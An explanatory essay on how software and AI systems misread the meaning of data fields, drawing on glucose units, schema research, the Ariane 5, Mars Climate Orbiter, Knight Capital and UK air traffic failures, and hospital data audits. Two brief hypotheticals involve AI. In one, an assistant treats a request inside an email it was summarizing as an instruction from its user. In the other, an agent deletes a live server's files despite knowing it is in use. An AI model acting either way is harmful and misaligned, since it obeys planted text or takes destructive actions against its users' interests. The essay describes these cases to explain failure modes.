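# Hidden assumptions about what an input field describes, and how they mislead AI systems

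## What it means to misread a data field

A data field is a named place for a value, such as a column in a database, a box on a form or one item in a message between two programs. Anyone who reads a field has to decide what its value describes, and can get this wrong even when the value is correct and neatly formatted. Suppose a hospital's software receives a blood test in which a field named "glucose" holds the number 20, with no unit.

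Laboratories in the United States report blood glucose in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), while those in Europe and other places use millimoles per liter (mmol/L). *Safety Alert on Blood Glucose Meters* (Rados, 2006), an article in the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the conversion: 1 mmol/L of glucose equals 18 mg/dL. After fasting, a person without diabetes usually measures below 100 mg/dL, or 5.5 mmol/L. If a glucose value of 20 is in mmol/L, it equals 360 mg/dL, which is dangerously high, and the patient probably needs insulin to lower it. If it is in mg/dL, the level is dangerously low, the patient needs sugar at once, and insulin could be fatal. A check that the field contains a positive number would pass in either case.

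Glucose meters have caused this confusion in people's homes. Some models could display either mg/dL or mmol/L, and Rados described users who switched units by accident while setting the clock or changing the battery, and meters that switched after a fall. A spokesperson for the manufacturer Abbott Diabetes Care expected anyone familiar with their meter to notice, but some people who knew their meters well did not. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Roche Diabetes Care, Inc., AccuChek Guide Meter* (2024) concerned 48 meters that could show mmol/L to users who expected mg/dL. The agency warned that such a user might take a result to be about 18 times lower than the true level and repeatedly eat carbohydrates to treat a low that did not exist.

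Values without usable units are not rare in hospital data either. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* reports that up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems have missing or inconsistent units, even when they carry the correct standard code for the test.

### Producers, consumers and two senses of "type"

A value's producer is the system or person that writes it, and its consumer is the system that reads it and acts on it. An input channel is the route between them, such as a sensor, a database column, a message, a software tool's result or a person's prompt to a language model.

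Every value has a storage type, which is the form in which a system holds it, such as integer, text or date. It also has a semantic type, which is what the value means, including the quantity, its unit, the entity it describes, its kind and its status. The storage type of the value 20 is "number", while its semantic type might be "this patient's blood glucose in mmol/L, as measured this morning". Software enforces storage types but not semantic types, so a database will reject the word "high" in a numeric column but accept 20 whatever it means. A consumer that treats a field as having a particular semantic type without checking is making a type assumption.

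The declared structure of a dataset or message is its schema. A schema lists the fields and their storage types, and only sometimes their meanings. Siegel and Madnick, in *A Metadata Approach to Resolving Semantic Conflicts*, gave an example in 1991 that still serves. A table of financial instruments has a column for the trade price, with 115.25 for IBM on the New York Stock Exchange and 1107.25 for a telecom share in Madrid. The table has no column for currency. The New York price is in dollars and is the latest trade price, whereas the Madrid price is in pesetas and is the latest "nominal" price. Siegel and Madnick wrote the missing knowledge as a function:

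F: (instrument type, exchange) → (price status, currency)

A consumer needs F to work out what each price means from the other columns. If it has only the schema, it will probably compare 115.25 with 1107.25 as if both were dollars.

Semantic interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange data and give it the same meaning. *Using Semantic Values to Facilitate Interoperability Among Heterogeneous Information Systems* (Siegel, Sciore and Rosenthal, 1993) proposes that systems achieve this by exchanging "semantic values", which are pieces of data together with their context. A context is a set of properties, whose values can have contexts of their own. For instance, the context of a dividend of 1.25 includes its currency (US dollars) and payment period (quarterly), and the context of the payment period includes the date the cycle starts. A bare number is a semantic value with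 an empty context. The consumer still needs a context to use the number, so it supplies one from habit, which is how most type assumptions arise.

### Five things a consumer may assume

A consumer can be wrong about the quantity and unit, the referent, the kind of entity, the record status or the speaker.

*Quantity and unit.* A shipping program reads "weight: 12" as kilograms when the warehouse recorded pounds. Even a program that knows both units will convert wrongly if it mistakes the substance being measured. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives the conversion factor between mmol/L and mg/dL as 18 for glucose but 11.312 for creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to judge kidney function. A dedicated column for units doesn't guarantee a usable unit either, and the same paper lists "??", "77" and "NULL" among the entries its method had to handle.

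A value's *referent* is the particular person, object, place or system it is about. Suppose two clinics each number their patients from 1 and then merge their records. A potassium result for patient 312 at one clinic ends up in the chart of patient 312 at the other. The quantity and unit are right, but the wrong person gets the treatment.

*Kind of entity.* A shop's software passes a refund program a field named "id" that holds 5521, an order number. The program treats it as a customer number, finds a customer 5521, and sends that customer the money. The program has mistaken what kind of thing the number identifies, whereas the merged clinics knew they had a patient but picked the wrong one. Kashyap and Sheth (1996), in *Semantic and schematic similarities between database objects*, call such fields homonyms. Their examples include a column named "Id#" that identifies students in one table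 and books in another, and a table called "TICKETS" that could hold cinema tickets or traffic violations.

*Record status.* A value may be a measurement, a default, a diagnostic message, a test entry or part of a simulation. If a freezer sensor sends 0.0 until it has taken its first measurement, a monitoring program that treats that value as a temperature reading will wrongly report that the food is thawing. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* treated every laboratory entry of "0" as missing because the clinical records used 0 as a placeholder for unavailable results.

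Sometimes a field's producer uses the same value for different conditions, so readers can't tell which one it describes. FDA's *Risks of Using TRUE METRIX Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems by Trividia Health* (2026) describes meters that display the error code E-5 both when glucose is above 600 mg/dL, which is an emergency, and when there is a fault with the test strip, in which case the level could be anything. Even a careful user could not tell from the display which had happened. By January 16, 2026, the manufacturer had reported 114 serious injuries and one death associated with the problem.

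An AI system can wrongly assume who is speaking in a text field, or whether the words are information or an instruction. Suppose a person asks an AI assistant to summarize a supplier's email that says, "Please send the signed contract to our new address." The person wants that sentence summarized. If the assistant sends the contract, it has mistaken the supplier's request for an instruction from its user.

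### How database research classified differences of meaning

Researchers have long studied most of the items on this list under the name semantic heterogeneity. In the 1980s, organizations were trying to connect databases that separate teams had designed, and data on the same subject had different meanings in different databases. Batini, Lenzerini and Navathe compared methods for merging schemas in 1986 and catalogued the conflicts of naming and structure that each method had to resolve. Kashyap and Sheth later classified conflicts more finely, into five classes. The table pairs an example of each class with the assumption that a consumer would most likely get wrong.

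| Where the databases differ | Example from Kashyap and Sheth | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a single field | The default age for an adult is 18 in one database and 21 in another | Record status |
| Definition of an entity | One database identifies students by social security number, another by name | Referent |
| Stored values | Two databases give the same ship a weight of 100 and of 200 | Often none: one value may be wrong or out of date |
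| Level of abstraction | One database holds the weight of each ship, another the average weight in a convoy | Quantity, referent |
| Data in one schema, structure in another | A stock's code is a value in one database, a column name in a second and a table name in a third | Kind of entity |

Conflicts of unit and scale also belong in the first row. The speaker doesn't appear in any row, probably because programs then got their instructions from programmers and used databases only for values.

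Firat (2003), in *Information Integration Using Contextual Knowledge and Ontology Merging*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, cut the subject differently, after comparing commercial databases of company accounts. Two of them, Worldscope and Disclosure, covered the same companies and still showed variations of 4% for total assets, 20% for net sales, 40% for the number of employees and 92% for five-year growth in earnings per share. The databases' owner put the variations down to differences in how each one defined and represented its items. Firat distinguished three sources of such disagreement:

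- Contextual differences arise when a shared definition leaves something open. Two sources gave the sales of the carmaker Fiat as 93,719,340,540 and 45,871.5. Both were right: one counted thousands of the local currency and the other millions of US dollars.
- Ontological differences lie in the definitions themselves. One "price" includes tax and another does not, or one count of employees includes temporary staff.
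- Temporal differences come from change within a source. The formula that related Exxon's revenues in Worldscope to its net sales in Disclosure was different before and after 1996.

The Fiat figures differ by a factor of about two million, so anyone who sees them side by side will suspect a difference of units. Ontological differences, such as whether a price includes tax, are harder to notice and in that respect more dangerous, because the two readings are close enough that neither looks absurd.

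### Why programs cannot match schemas entirely on their own

Schema matching means finding which fields in two schemas correspond. Schema-matching programs compare field names, storage types, permitted ranges and sample values, then propose likely pairs. They save a great deal of work, but people still have to confirm the results, and better software removes only some of the reasons for this.

Data fields with similar structures can have different meanings. Kashyap and Sheth consider a field for a person's name and one for a department's name. Both hold short text, and a program can define a mapping between them, but they describe different things. Kashyap and Sheth argue that structural equivalence is necessary but not sufficient for equivalence of meaning.

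The knowledge needed to interpret a field may also lie outside the data. Siegel and colleagues located it in system manuals, users' minds and the code of conversion routines. Firat doubted that writing all of it down was possible or even desirable, and any description uses terms that the consumer of the data must already understand. Siegel and Madnick addressed this with a small base vocabulary that all the systems share, made up of terms such as "US dollars" that need no further explanation. Anything expressed outside that vocabulary still cannot be compared.

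Two fields can correspond for one purpose and not for another. Siegel and colleagues discuss a latest trade price and a latest closing price. They considered it reasonable for one application to treat the two as interchangeable, for another to estimate one from the other by a formula, and for a third to refuse to compare them. Inspecting the two columns won't show which choice is right, because that depends on what the consumer intends to do with the data.

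Freire argues in *Semantic Data Systems* that data systems have for decades relied on people to understand what the data means, and that large language models can now reason about meaning from background knowledge. This helps when a column has a cryptic name or no description. But if a glucose value of 20 has no unit, background knowledge can only suggest which unit is more likely. It may well favor mmol/L, because 20 mmol/L is about 360 mg/dL, a far more common level than 20 mg/dL. If the patient is really at 20 mg/dL, that reading could be fatal because it mistakes dangerously low glucose for high glucose.

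### Systems that learn, and systems that act

In conventional software, a programmer writes the type assumption into the code, knowingly or not, whereas a trained model learns it from examples. Suppose a model learns from an American hospital's records, which all give glucose in mg/dL, to raise an alarm when the value falls below 70. A Toronto hospital that uses mmol/L installs it, and the model raises the alarm for a healthy patient whose result is 5. This is misgeneralization, in which competent behavior learned in training is wrong in a new situation because the system learned a rule other than the intended one. The developers intended the alarm to depend on the patient's glucose level, but the model learned to check only whether the number was below 70, which gave the same answers while every record used mg/dL.

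An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool may search the web, query a database or run a command on a computer. The agent reads each result and writes the next call, so it can turn a misreading into a well-formed request to another system within seconds. Nearly everything reaches the agent as text, including the user's request, the contents of a file, an error message and a stranger's web page. These all have the same storage type, so the agent has to infer the rest of the semantic type, including who is speaking, from wording and position.

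### Three failures that look alike

When a blood test guides a patient's treatment, a producer records a value, a consumer interprets it, and someone acts on the interpretation. Any of these steps can fail, and the harm may look the same whichever one does.

A person misreads a data field when the value is correct but they take it to mean something else, as when a doctor reads a glucose level of 20 mmol/L as 20 mg/dL. A corrupted value, by contrast, is wrong before anyone reads it. *Pseudohyperglycemia Secondary to High-Dose Intravenous Vitamin C Managed as Diabetic Ketoacidosis* reports that vitamin C infusions interfere with one type of glucose test strip and produce falsely high readings, with discrepancies of 10 to 200 mg/dL. A nurse who reads such a meter can have the right unit and the right patient and still be wrong about the patient's blood glucose. Someone can also read a correct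 value correctly but fail to act on it. For example, a doctor understands that a patient is at 360 mg/dL and does nothing, or an AI agent notes that a server is in live use and deletes its files anyway.

The remedies differ. Using a different test strip fixes the interference from vitamin C, but printing the unit does not. A printed unit helps the doctor who would otherwise have misread the 20, but not an agent that already knew the server was live. To tell a misreading from a disregarded warning, an investigator needs evidence of how the person or system using the value understood it, which the outcome alone seldom provides. An agent's written reasoning can help, though it may be incomplete.

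Whether a value is corrupted or misread is sometimes a matter of interpretation too. The acne study contained fasting glucose entries such as 45, which its researchers took as 4.5 mmol/L without the decimal point and converted to 81 mg/dL, a normal level. The value was corrupt if a clerk had dropped the point, but if the clinic's software always stored tenths of a mmol/L, it was correct and anyone who read it as 45 mg/dL misread it. The researchers saw a recognizable pattern in the entries, which makes their correction plausible. But it was still a type assumption, because a living patient can also have a glucose level of 45 mg/dL.

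## Investigated failures in conventional software and health records

Four accidents between 1996 and 2023 left unusually good evidence of how software misreads a field. Investigators could examine the programs and logs, and in one case the memory of a wrecked computer, so they know what one system sent and what another did with it. People had written the type assumptions into these programs, none of which had learned anything from data, yet experienced engineering organizations still failed to notice them.

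### Ariane 5: diagnostic output read as flight data

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first launch on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the breakup to data passed between two onboard computers. An inertial reference unit measured the rocket's orientation and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers, then sent the measurements to the main computer, which steered by swiveling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that a standby could take over if the active one failed.

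The trouble began in a function that aligned the inertial unit while the rocket stood on the pad. The function served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed this to allow a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. One of its results, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion raised an error. The standby unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and the active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

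As it failed, the active unit sent the main computer a diagnostic bit pattern in place of some of the flight data. The main computer treated those bits as measurements and swiveled the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred. The rocket turned until it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired. The assumption that the bits were measurements had been true of every earlier message in the flight. Only the record status had changed, from measurement to diagnostic message, and the main computer didn't check it.

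The main computer's misreading of the diagnostic pattern explains the rocket's violent turn, but recognizing the pattern would probably not have saved the rocket. Both inertial units had already shut down and could not restart in flight, which left the rocket without guidance. The board considered the loss of the mission inevitable from the moment both units were down.

Other assumptions had caused that loss. The programmers had found seven variables that could overflow in this kind of conversion, but they protected only four. They believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three, including horizontal bias, small. Nobody appears to have checked this belief against a trajectory, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The alignment function also relied on the rocket standing still, so in flight it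 treated the rocket's real movement as sensor error. The specification required the unit to shut down after any software error, on the theory that errors come from random hardware faults and a backup would be healthy. The backup failed too because it ran the same software, with the same assumptions built in.

Two kinds of test could have revealed the problem. The supplier could have mounted a unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals from an Ariane 5 flight, but nobody ran that test. The project also simulated complete flights on the ground with much of the real equipment, but used software stand-ins for the two inertial units. The stand-ins could send only the messages their programmers had thought of, so they were poorly suited to revealing an unexpected one. Engineers had originally planned to include the real units but changed their minds in 1992, partly because they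 considered the units already qualified and partly because the artificial test signals weren't precise enough. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but would have given up some precision to test the whole system.

Among its 14 recommendations, the board asked the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about values from other equipment, and to check each against the equipment's stated limits. It also told the project never to let a sensor stop sending its best available data. This would have helped in 1996, when the hardware was working, because the main computer would have kept receiving the kind of data it was designed to use. But a best estimate from a failing unit is not a measurement, so the main computer would also need a separate status field that it had to check before using the value.

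### Mars Climate Orbiter: pound-force seconds read as newton-seconds

The Ariane specification left out the information that mattered. When NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter three years later, the specification was correct, but one of the two programs didn't follow it.

The Mars Climate Orbiter controlled its orientation with flywheels, which slowly built up momentum from the pressure of sunlight. To slow the wheels down, it fired small thrusters, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated its path. After each firing, a ground program wrote the impulse, meaning force multiplied by time, to a file that the navigators used. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the program wrote the impulse in pound-force seconds, although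 the interface specification required newton-seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software, which treated the values as newton-seconds, underestimated every push by that factor.

A single firing had a small effect. It changed the spacecraft's velocity by the impulse divided by the spacecraft's mass, which was 629 kg at launch. A firing of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, would change the velocity by 44.5 / 629, or about 7 centimeters per second. A program that read the 10 as newton-seconds would calculate 10 / 629, or 1.6 centimeters per second.

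These errors accumulated over nine months, faster than planned. The spacecraft had a solar array on only one side, so sunlight twisted it more than it did an earlier orbiter with symmetrical arrays. Engineers had intended to flip the spacecraft by 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect, but dropped the idea without telling the navigators. As a result, the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected.

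For the first four months, the navigators couldn't use the files because of format errors and mistakes in how the files described the spacecraft's orientation. They worked instead from the contractor's e-mails about when the thrusters fired. By April 1999 engineers had corrected the format, and within a week the navigators saw signs that the files understated the effect of the thrusters. A format check could have found the earlier faults but not the unit error, which remained in a correctly formatted file.

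The navigators had trouble finding the problem. They measured the spacecraft's velocity from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows movement toward or away from Earth, but the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The spacecraft's own software provided a better comparison, because it did the same calculation in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. NASA's board thought an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the unit error.

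The last planned course correction, on September 15, was meant to bring the spacecraft to 226 km above Mars at its closest point. Over the following week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. Engineers considered 80 km the lowest survivable altitude. The team discussed an emergency maneuver but had not prepared one. After the loss on September 23, the navigators asked the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and within two days the engineers' figures turned out to be in the wrong unit. Recalculating with the right unit gave an altitude of 57 km.

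A conversation between producer and consumer quickly settled the matter. The navigators had noticed discrepancies since the spring but had raised them informally and by e-mail instead of through the project's anomaly-reporting system.

The board found that the ground program's developers had not properly used the interface specification during development or testing. It found no evidence that anyone had tested the program end to end, from the thruster data to the navigators' results. The navigation team joined shortly before launch and took no part in testing the ground software. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) also blamed a verification process that never confirmed the software met its requirements.

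Siegel and Madnick's table of share prices had no column for currency, and the obvious remedy is to add one. In this case, the unit was already written down, and the navigators reasonably relied on it. The board therefore recommended that the companion mission, Mars Polar Lander, audit all data transferred between the two organizations against the specification and check units throughout the project. A rule that every impulse in the file carry its unit, with a program that rejected any unit but the specified one, would have caught the mismatch only if the producer had labeled the data correctly.

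### Knight Capital: one flag with two meanings

Software can also misread a field when the field's meaning changes but one copy of the program is not updated. Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into child orders that it sent to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the router lost the company over $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

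Each order could carry a flag, a field that the router read as yes or no. "Yes" had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In July 2012, programmers reused the flag to activate code for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers.

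On August 1, when the program opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth treated the same flag as an instruction to run Power Peg. The orders were correct and clear to the people who sent them, but the flag's meaning depended on which server received it.

Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending child orders without limit. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The misread flag activated Power Peg, but the loss would have been far smaller if the counter had still worked.

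In one attempt at a repair, Knight's engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so the flag now had its old meaning on all of them.

Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The messages were correct, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, employees generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. Another part of Knight's order system detected that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't send that information to the router.

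Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. It also had no control comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have shown the flood of child orders whatever its cause. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the events. So could a process for reading the error messages, and a rule in 2005 requiring Knight to retest Power Peg could have revealed the missing counter. A new flag with a new name would also have avoided the collision, because the eighth server would not have recognized it. In the settlement, Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls.

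The order describes an earlier misreading at Knight that concerned record status. In October 2011, the company used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. When trading opened on Monday, one of its desks was still using that data to generate price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The company responded with fixes for that system, such as a new item on the recovery checklist. The SEC criticized Knight for preventing only an exact repeat. Knight never considered more generally how to stop its systems from acting on data that didn't describe the market.

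### Britain's air traffic failure: two places called DVL

On August 28, 2023, one flight plan stopped the automatic processing of all flight plans for UK airspace. A flight plan describes a route partly as a series of waypoints, which are named positions that aircraft fly between. Waypoints have short letter codes, and more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the UK Civil Aviation Authority commissioned from an outside panel, explains how one shared code caused the failure.

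The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris. Before its plan reached Britain, a European system converted it to a standard format and added waypoints. Software at NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control, then had to find the part of the route that crossed UK airspace. It identified the waypoint APSOV as the entry point and searched for an exit point whose code also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected SITET and then ETRAT because the European system had added them. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France.

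The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software compared the codes and accepted the match, so it identified the wrong place by a code that two places shared, much as the merged clinics both had a patient 312. The resulting route showed the aircraft leaving UK airspace long before entering it.

Unlike the main computer on Ariane 5, this software detected that its result made no sense. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself so that air traffic controllers wouldn't receive bad data. The backup then processed the same plan with the same logic and disconnected too, so both had stopped within 20 seconds. Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 800 in a busy period. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.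 It caused no reported safety incidents.

The check on the route worked, but the damage came from what the software did next. NATS argued in its investigation that the software must not ignore a troublesome plan, because controllers need accurate information about every aircraft. That is a good reason not to delete the plan, but staff could have entered it by hand if the software had identified which plan to set aside. Instead, its log recorded that something had gone wrong, along with data that engineers had to interpret. The failure began at 8:32, and NATS contacted the software's manufacturer at 12:39. Within about 20 minutes, the manufacturer had shown staff how to isolate the message, although nobody yet understood why it was a problem.

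NATS had asked for logic that would have handled this case, but the manufacturer inadvertently left it out of the code. Testing didn't reveal the omission because no test included the right combination of waypoints. NATS counted six attributes that a flight plan had to have at once to cause the failure, and the software had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without it. NATS therefore concluded that nobody can foresee and test every combination, and it recommended no change to its design method.

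This is true of combinations but less convincing about the underlying hazard. The panel noted that the aviation industry was well aware of shared codes. Testers could therefore have put duplicate codes at many points along a route without having to imagine this particular flight. An identifier that combined the code with the waypoint's coordinates would have distinguished Deauville from Devil's Lake.

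NATS installed filters soon after the failure and corrected the software within 21 days. Most of its other major recommendations concerned the response, including clearer technical documentation and earlier calls to the manufacturer. The independent panel's review led to 34 recommendations, and the CAA's *Final Status Update on CAP3193 Recommendations* (2026) reports that all are complete or part of continuing practice.

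### How often hospitals report such failures

Investigations of four accidents can explain how misreadings happen, but not how common they are. Hospital safety reports provide rough counts. Staff file a report when something threatens a patient's safety, and researchers then sort the reports by cause. The closest category to a misread field is usually interoperability, which covers problems exchanging data between systems.

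Li, Clarke and colleagues (*The Impact of Electronic Health Record Interoperability on Safety and Quality*, 2022) reviewed 12 studies from high-income countries. Two of the studies counted such reports in the United States. Adams and colleagues (2017) examined reports about health information technology, and Howe and colleagues (2018) examined reports in which electronic records may have contributed to harm. Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues (*Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents*, 2021) classified reports from a Finnish university hospital that had just begun to install a new record system. Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (*Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, 2026) asked Swiss physicians to describe incidents from the previous four weeks.

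| Study | Incidents classified | Interoperability or interface problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | 2,625 | 209 | 8.0% |
| Howe and colleagues | 557 | 102 | 18.3% |
| Palojoki and colleagues | 427 | 96 | 22.5% |
| Schwappach and colleagues | 385 | 34 | 8.8% |

These percentages include interoperability problems such as laboratory results that never arrive, so they aren't rates of misread fields. Li and colleagues sort the 209 reports by type of care, with 42 about medication, 33 about laboratory work and 22 about radiology. They don't separate data with the wrong meaning from late or missing data in either American study.

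The Swiss physicians described a mixture of problems under interoperability. One wrote that results from a night-time laboratory did not transfer automatically, and another that intensive care staff had to retype printed records from the emergency department. A third worked with two unconnected record systems, where opening a patient's file in one did not open the same patient's file in the other. Only this third problem clearly risks a misreading, since a physician could mistake one patient's data for another's.

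Misread fields also appear in other categories. Schwappach and colleagues classified 65 incidents as errors in identifying or selecting patients. In one, a physician searched for a patient and clicked on the name, then discovered that the previous patient's record was still open. Under system errors, they listed a record system that by default dispensed Fragmin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in "pieces" instead of international units. A count of interoperability problems would miss both incidents, so the true share of misread fields could be lower or higher than the percentages in the table.

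The studies do agree that many of these failures happen within a single organization. In Finland, 39 of the 96 interface problems arose between components of the same record system, and another 35 between different record systems in the same organization. Adams and colleagues also found more problems between systems inside a facility than in exchanges with outside providers. Systems in the same organization can evidently still interpret the same data differently, as Knight's eight servers did.

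### What incident reports leave out

An incident enters these counts only if someone notices it, decides to report it and describes it well enough for a researcher to classify. Of the 398 Swiss physicians who recalled a recent incident, 49.7% had not reported it through a formal channel, and 17.6% had told no one. In Finland, researchers rejected 74 of 501 relevant reports, mostly because the reports contained too little information. Schwappach and colleagues add that staff may file an error under "medication" when the design of the record system caused it, and that some software contracts restrict what clinicians may disclose about faults.

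Changes in the number of reports are hard to interpret too. The Finnish hospital recorded 82 incidents related to electronic records in the six months before it introduced its new system and 501 in the six months after. The new system may well have caused more errors, but staff struggling with unfamiliar software also watch it more closely and have more reason to complain. Reports about everything else fell from 493 to 410 over the same period, which suggests that some of the increase came from staff shifting their attention to the new system.

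The four hospital studies also have no common denominator. None counts how many fields people or programs read, so we can't calculate the chance of misreading one. The percentages depend heavily on what the researchers chose to divide by. Adams and colleagues' 209 reports make up 8% of the reports on health information technology, but only about 0.012% of the 1.735 million safety reports of every kind that the researchers searched. The two American counts can't be added together because both draw on reports from Pennsylvania's safety system in overlapping years and may include some of the same incidents.

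Even with a reliable total, a failure rate can mislead if it counts only visible failures. NATS could say that its software had processed 15 million flight plans before the one that stopped it. This shows only that none of the earlier plans had caused the same breakdown, and the software may have misread some of them. The misread DVL came to light because it produced an impossible route. The software's check would not have caught a mistaken waypoint that produced a plausible one.

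Silent errors are probably the largest gap in the record of investigated failures. A nurse may act on another patient's potassium result and do no harm because both patients had normal levels. Nobody has a reason to file a report, although the same mistake could kill the next patient. Major accident investigations select even more strongly for visible harm. If Mars Climate Orbiter had passed above 80 km, its unit error might have remained an unexplained nuisance for the navigators.

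### What an audit of hospital data found

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by examining the data directly, whether or not anyone has been harmed. *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data Through Iterative Refinement* (Rosenau, Behrend et al., 2024) examined data at 20 German university hospitals. The hospitals had agreed to describe their data in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a widely used standard for exchanging health records. FHIR lets a group of users define a profile, a set of stricter rules for a type of record, such as which fields are mandatory and which codes they may contain.

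Rosenau and colleagues were working on a national search tool that tells researchers how many patients meet certain criteria, such as a white blood cell count in a given range. The tool has no access to individual records at the hospitals, so its designers had to assume what the fields would contain. The team wrote these assumptions as FHIR profiles and gave each hospital a program to test its own data against them, using up to 500 records per profile. These profiles resemble the inventory of implicit assumptions that the Ariane board had recommended, in a form that a computer can check.

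Laboratory results caused the most trouble. Each type of test has a code from LOINC, an international catalog that also specifies whether the result should be a quantity or a description. Hospitals repeatedly put descriptions under codes for quantities, and sometimes put quantities under codes for descriptions. Often the description marked a failed measurement. Some hospitals used a standard code for "invalid", while others used their own codes, which an outside reader couldn't interpret. A field meant for a measurement was also being used to record the measurement's status, much as Ariane's data channel had carried diagnostic output.

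The team also found 368 codes for quantitative tests for which at least one hospital did not use the expected unit. In 59 cases, the only difference was whether the "l" for liter was capitalized. Another 177 involved units that differ by a power of ten. For example, the same concentration gives a number 100 times larger in micrograms per deciliter than in milligrams per liter. Rosenau and colleagues judged that simple measures could resolve 298 of the 368 discrepancies. It is harder to correct a value when the unit label is missing or false.

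Some records left out facts that would change their meaning. FHIR has separate record types for a doctor's order for a drug, a confirmed dose and a statement that the patient takes it. Records of doses must include a status, because a dose may not have been completed. Several of the audited datasets lacked that field, so a reader couldn't tell whether the patient had received the drug. A program that assumed the patient had received it would produce a medication history that looked orderly but might be false.

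In the consent records, some codes granted a specific permission, while others stood for a set of permissions. Several hospitals entered only the broadest code, assuming it included the narrower ones. The search tool looked for the specific permission and found nothing. This did not endanger anyone's privacy, but it excluded patients who had agreed to take part.

The audit doesn't give an error rate either, because it counted types of test with a discrepancy, not the number of affected results. Many discrepancies would be harmless to a program that reads the unit beside each number and converts it, but the search tool couldn't do that quickly enough across so much data. When a hospital used an unexpected unit, its patients could drop out of the count, and the researcher would see only a slightly smaller number.

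## Why training does not reveal the assumption

The designers of the German search tool could list their assumptions about each field because they had made them themselves. The developers of a trained model have no such list. If every training example follows one convention, the model does equally well in training whether or not it checks which convention applies.

### The formal argument

Let s be a situation, such as a patient's actual glucose level, and let k be the convention or kind of entity behind a field, such as the unit. The system never receives s itself. It receives a value x:

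x = e_k(s)

Here e_k is the encoding under convention k. The mg/dL encoding is the patient's level in mg/dL, and the mmol/L encoding is that number divided by 18. The input may also include a cue c about the convention, such as a unit column or the hospital's name. The system follows a rule that turns x and c into an action. Training gives each action a loss, which measures how bad the action was in situation s, and searches for a rule with a low average loss.

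Suppose every training record uses the same convention, "old". If a rule that ignores c and a rule that reads c and converts the number when necessary give the same output on every record in that convention, they have the same loss on every training example. More records of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, so something besides the data, such as the model's design or its random starting point, decides which rule the model learns. If the input contains no cue to the convention, no rule can check it.

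Now suppose the convention changes to "new", so the system receives e_new(s). The rule that ignores c chooses an action for a different situation, s′:

s′ = e_old⁻¹(e_new(s))

The symbol e_old⁻¹ means decoding under the old convention, so s′ is the situation that x would have described during training. The system responds competently to s′, but the patient is in situation s.

In the invented example below, patients need sugar below 70 mg/dL, insulin above 250 mg/dL and nothing in between. The first three records are from training. The last three are for patients with the same glucose levels, recorded after the hospital switches to mmol/L.

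| True level (mg/dL) | Unit | Number in field | Right action | Rule that ignores the unit | Rule that reads the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | mg/dL | 54 | Sugar | Sugar | Sugar |
| 90 | mg/dL | 90 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 360 | mg/dL | 360 | Insulin | Insulin | Insulin |
| 54 | mmol/L | 3 | Sugar | Sugar | Sugar |
| 90 | mmol/L | 5 | Nothing | Sugar | Nothing |
| 360 | mmol/L | 20 | Insulin | Sugar | Insulin |

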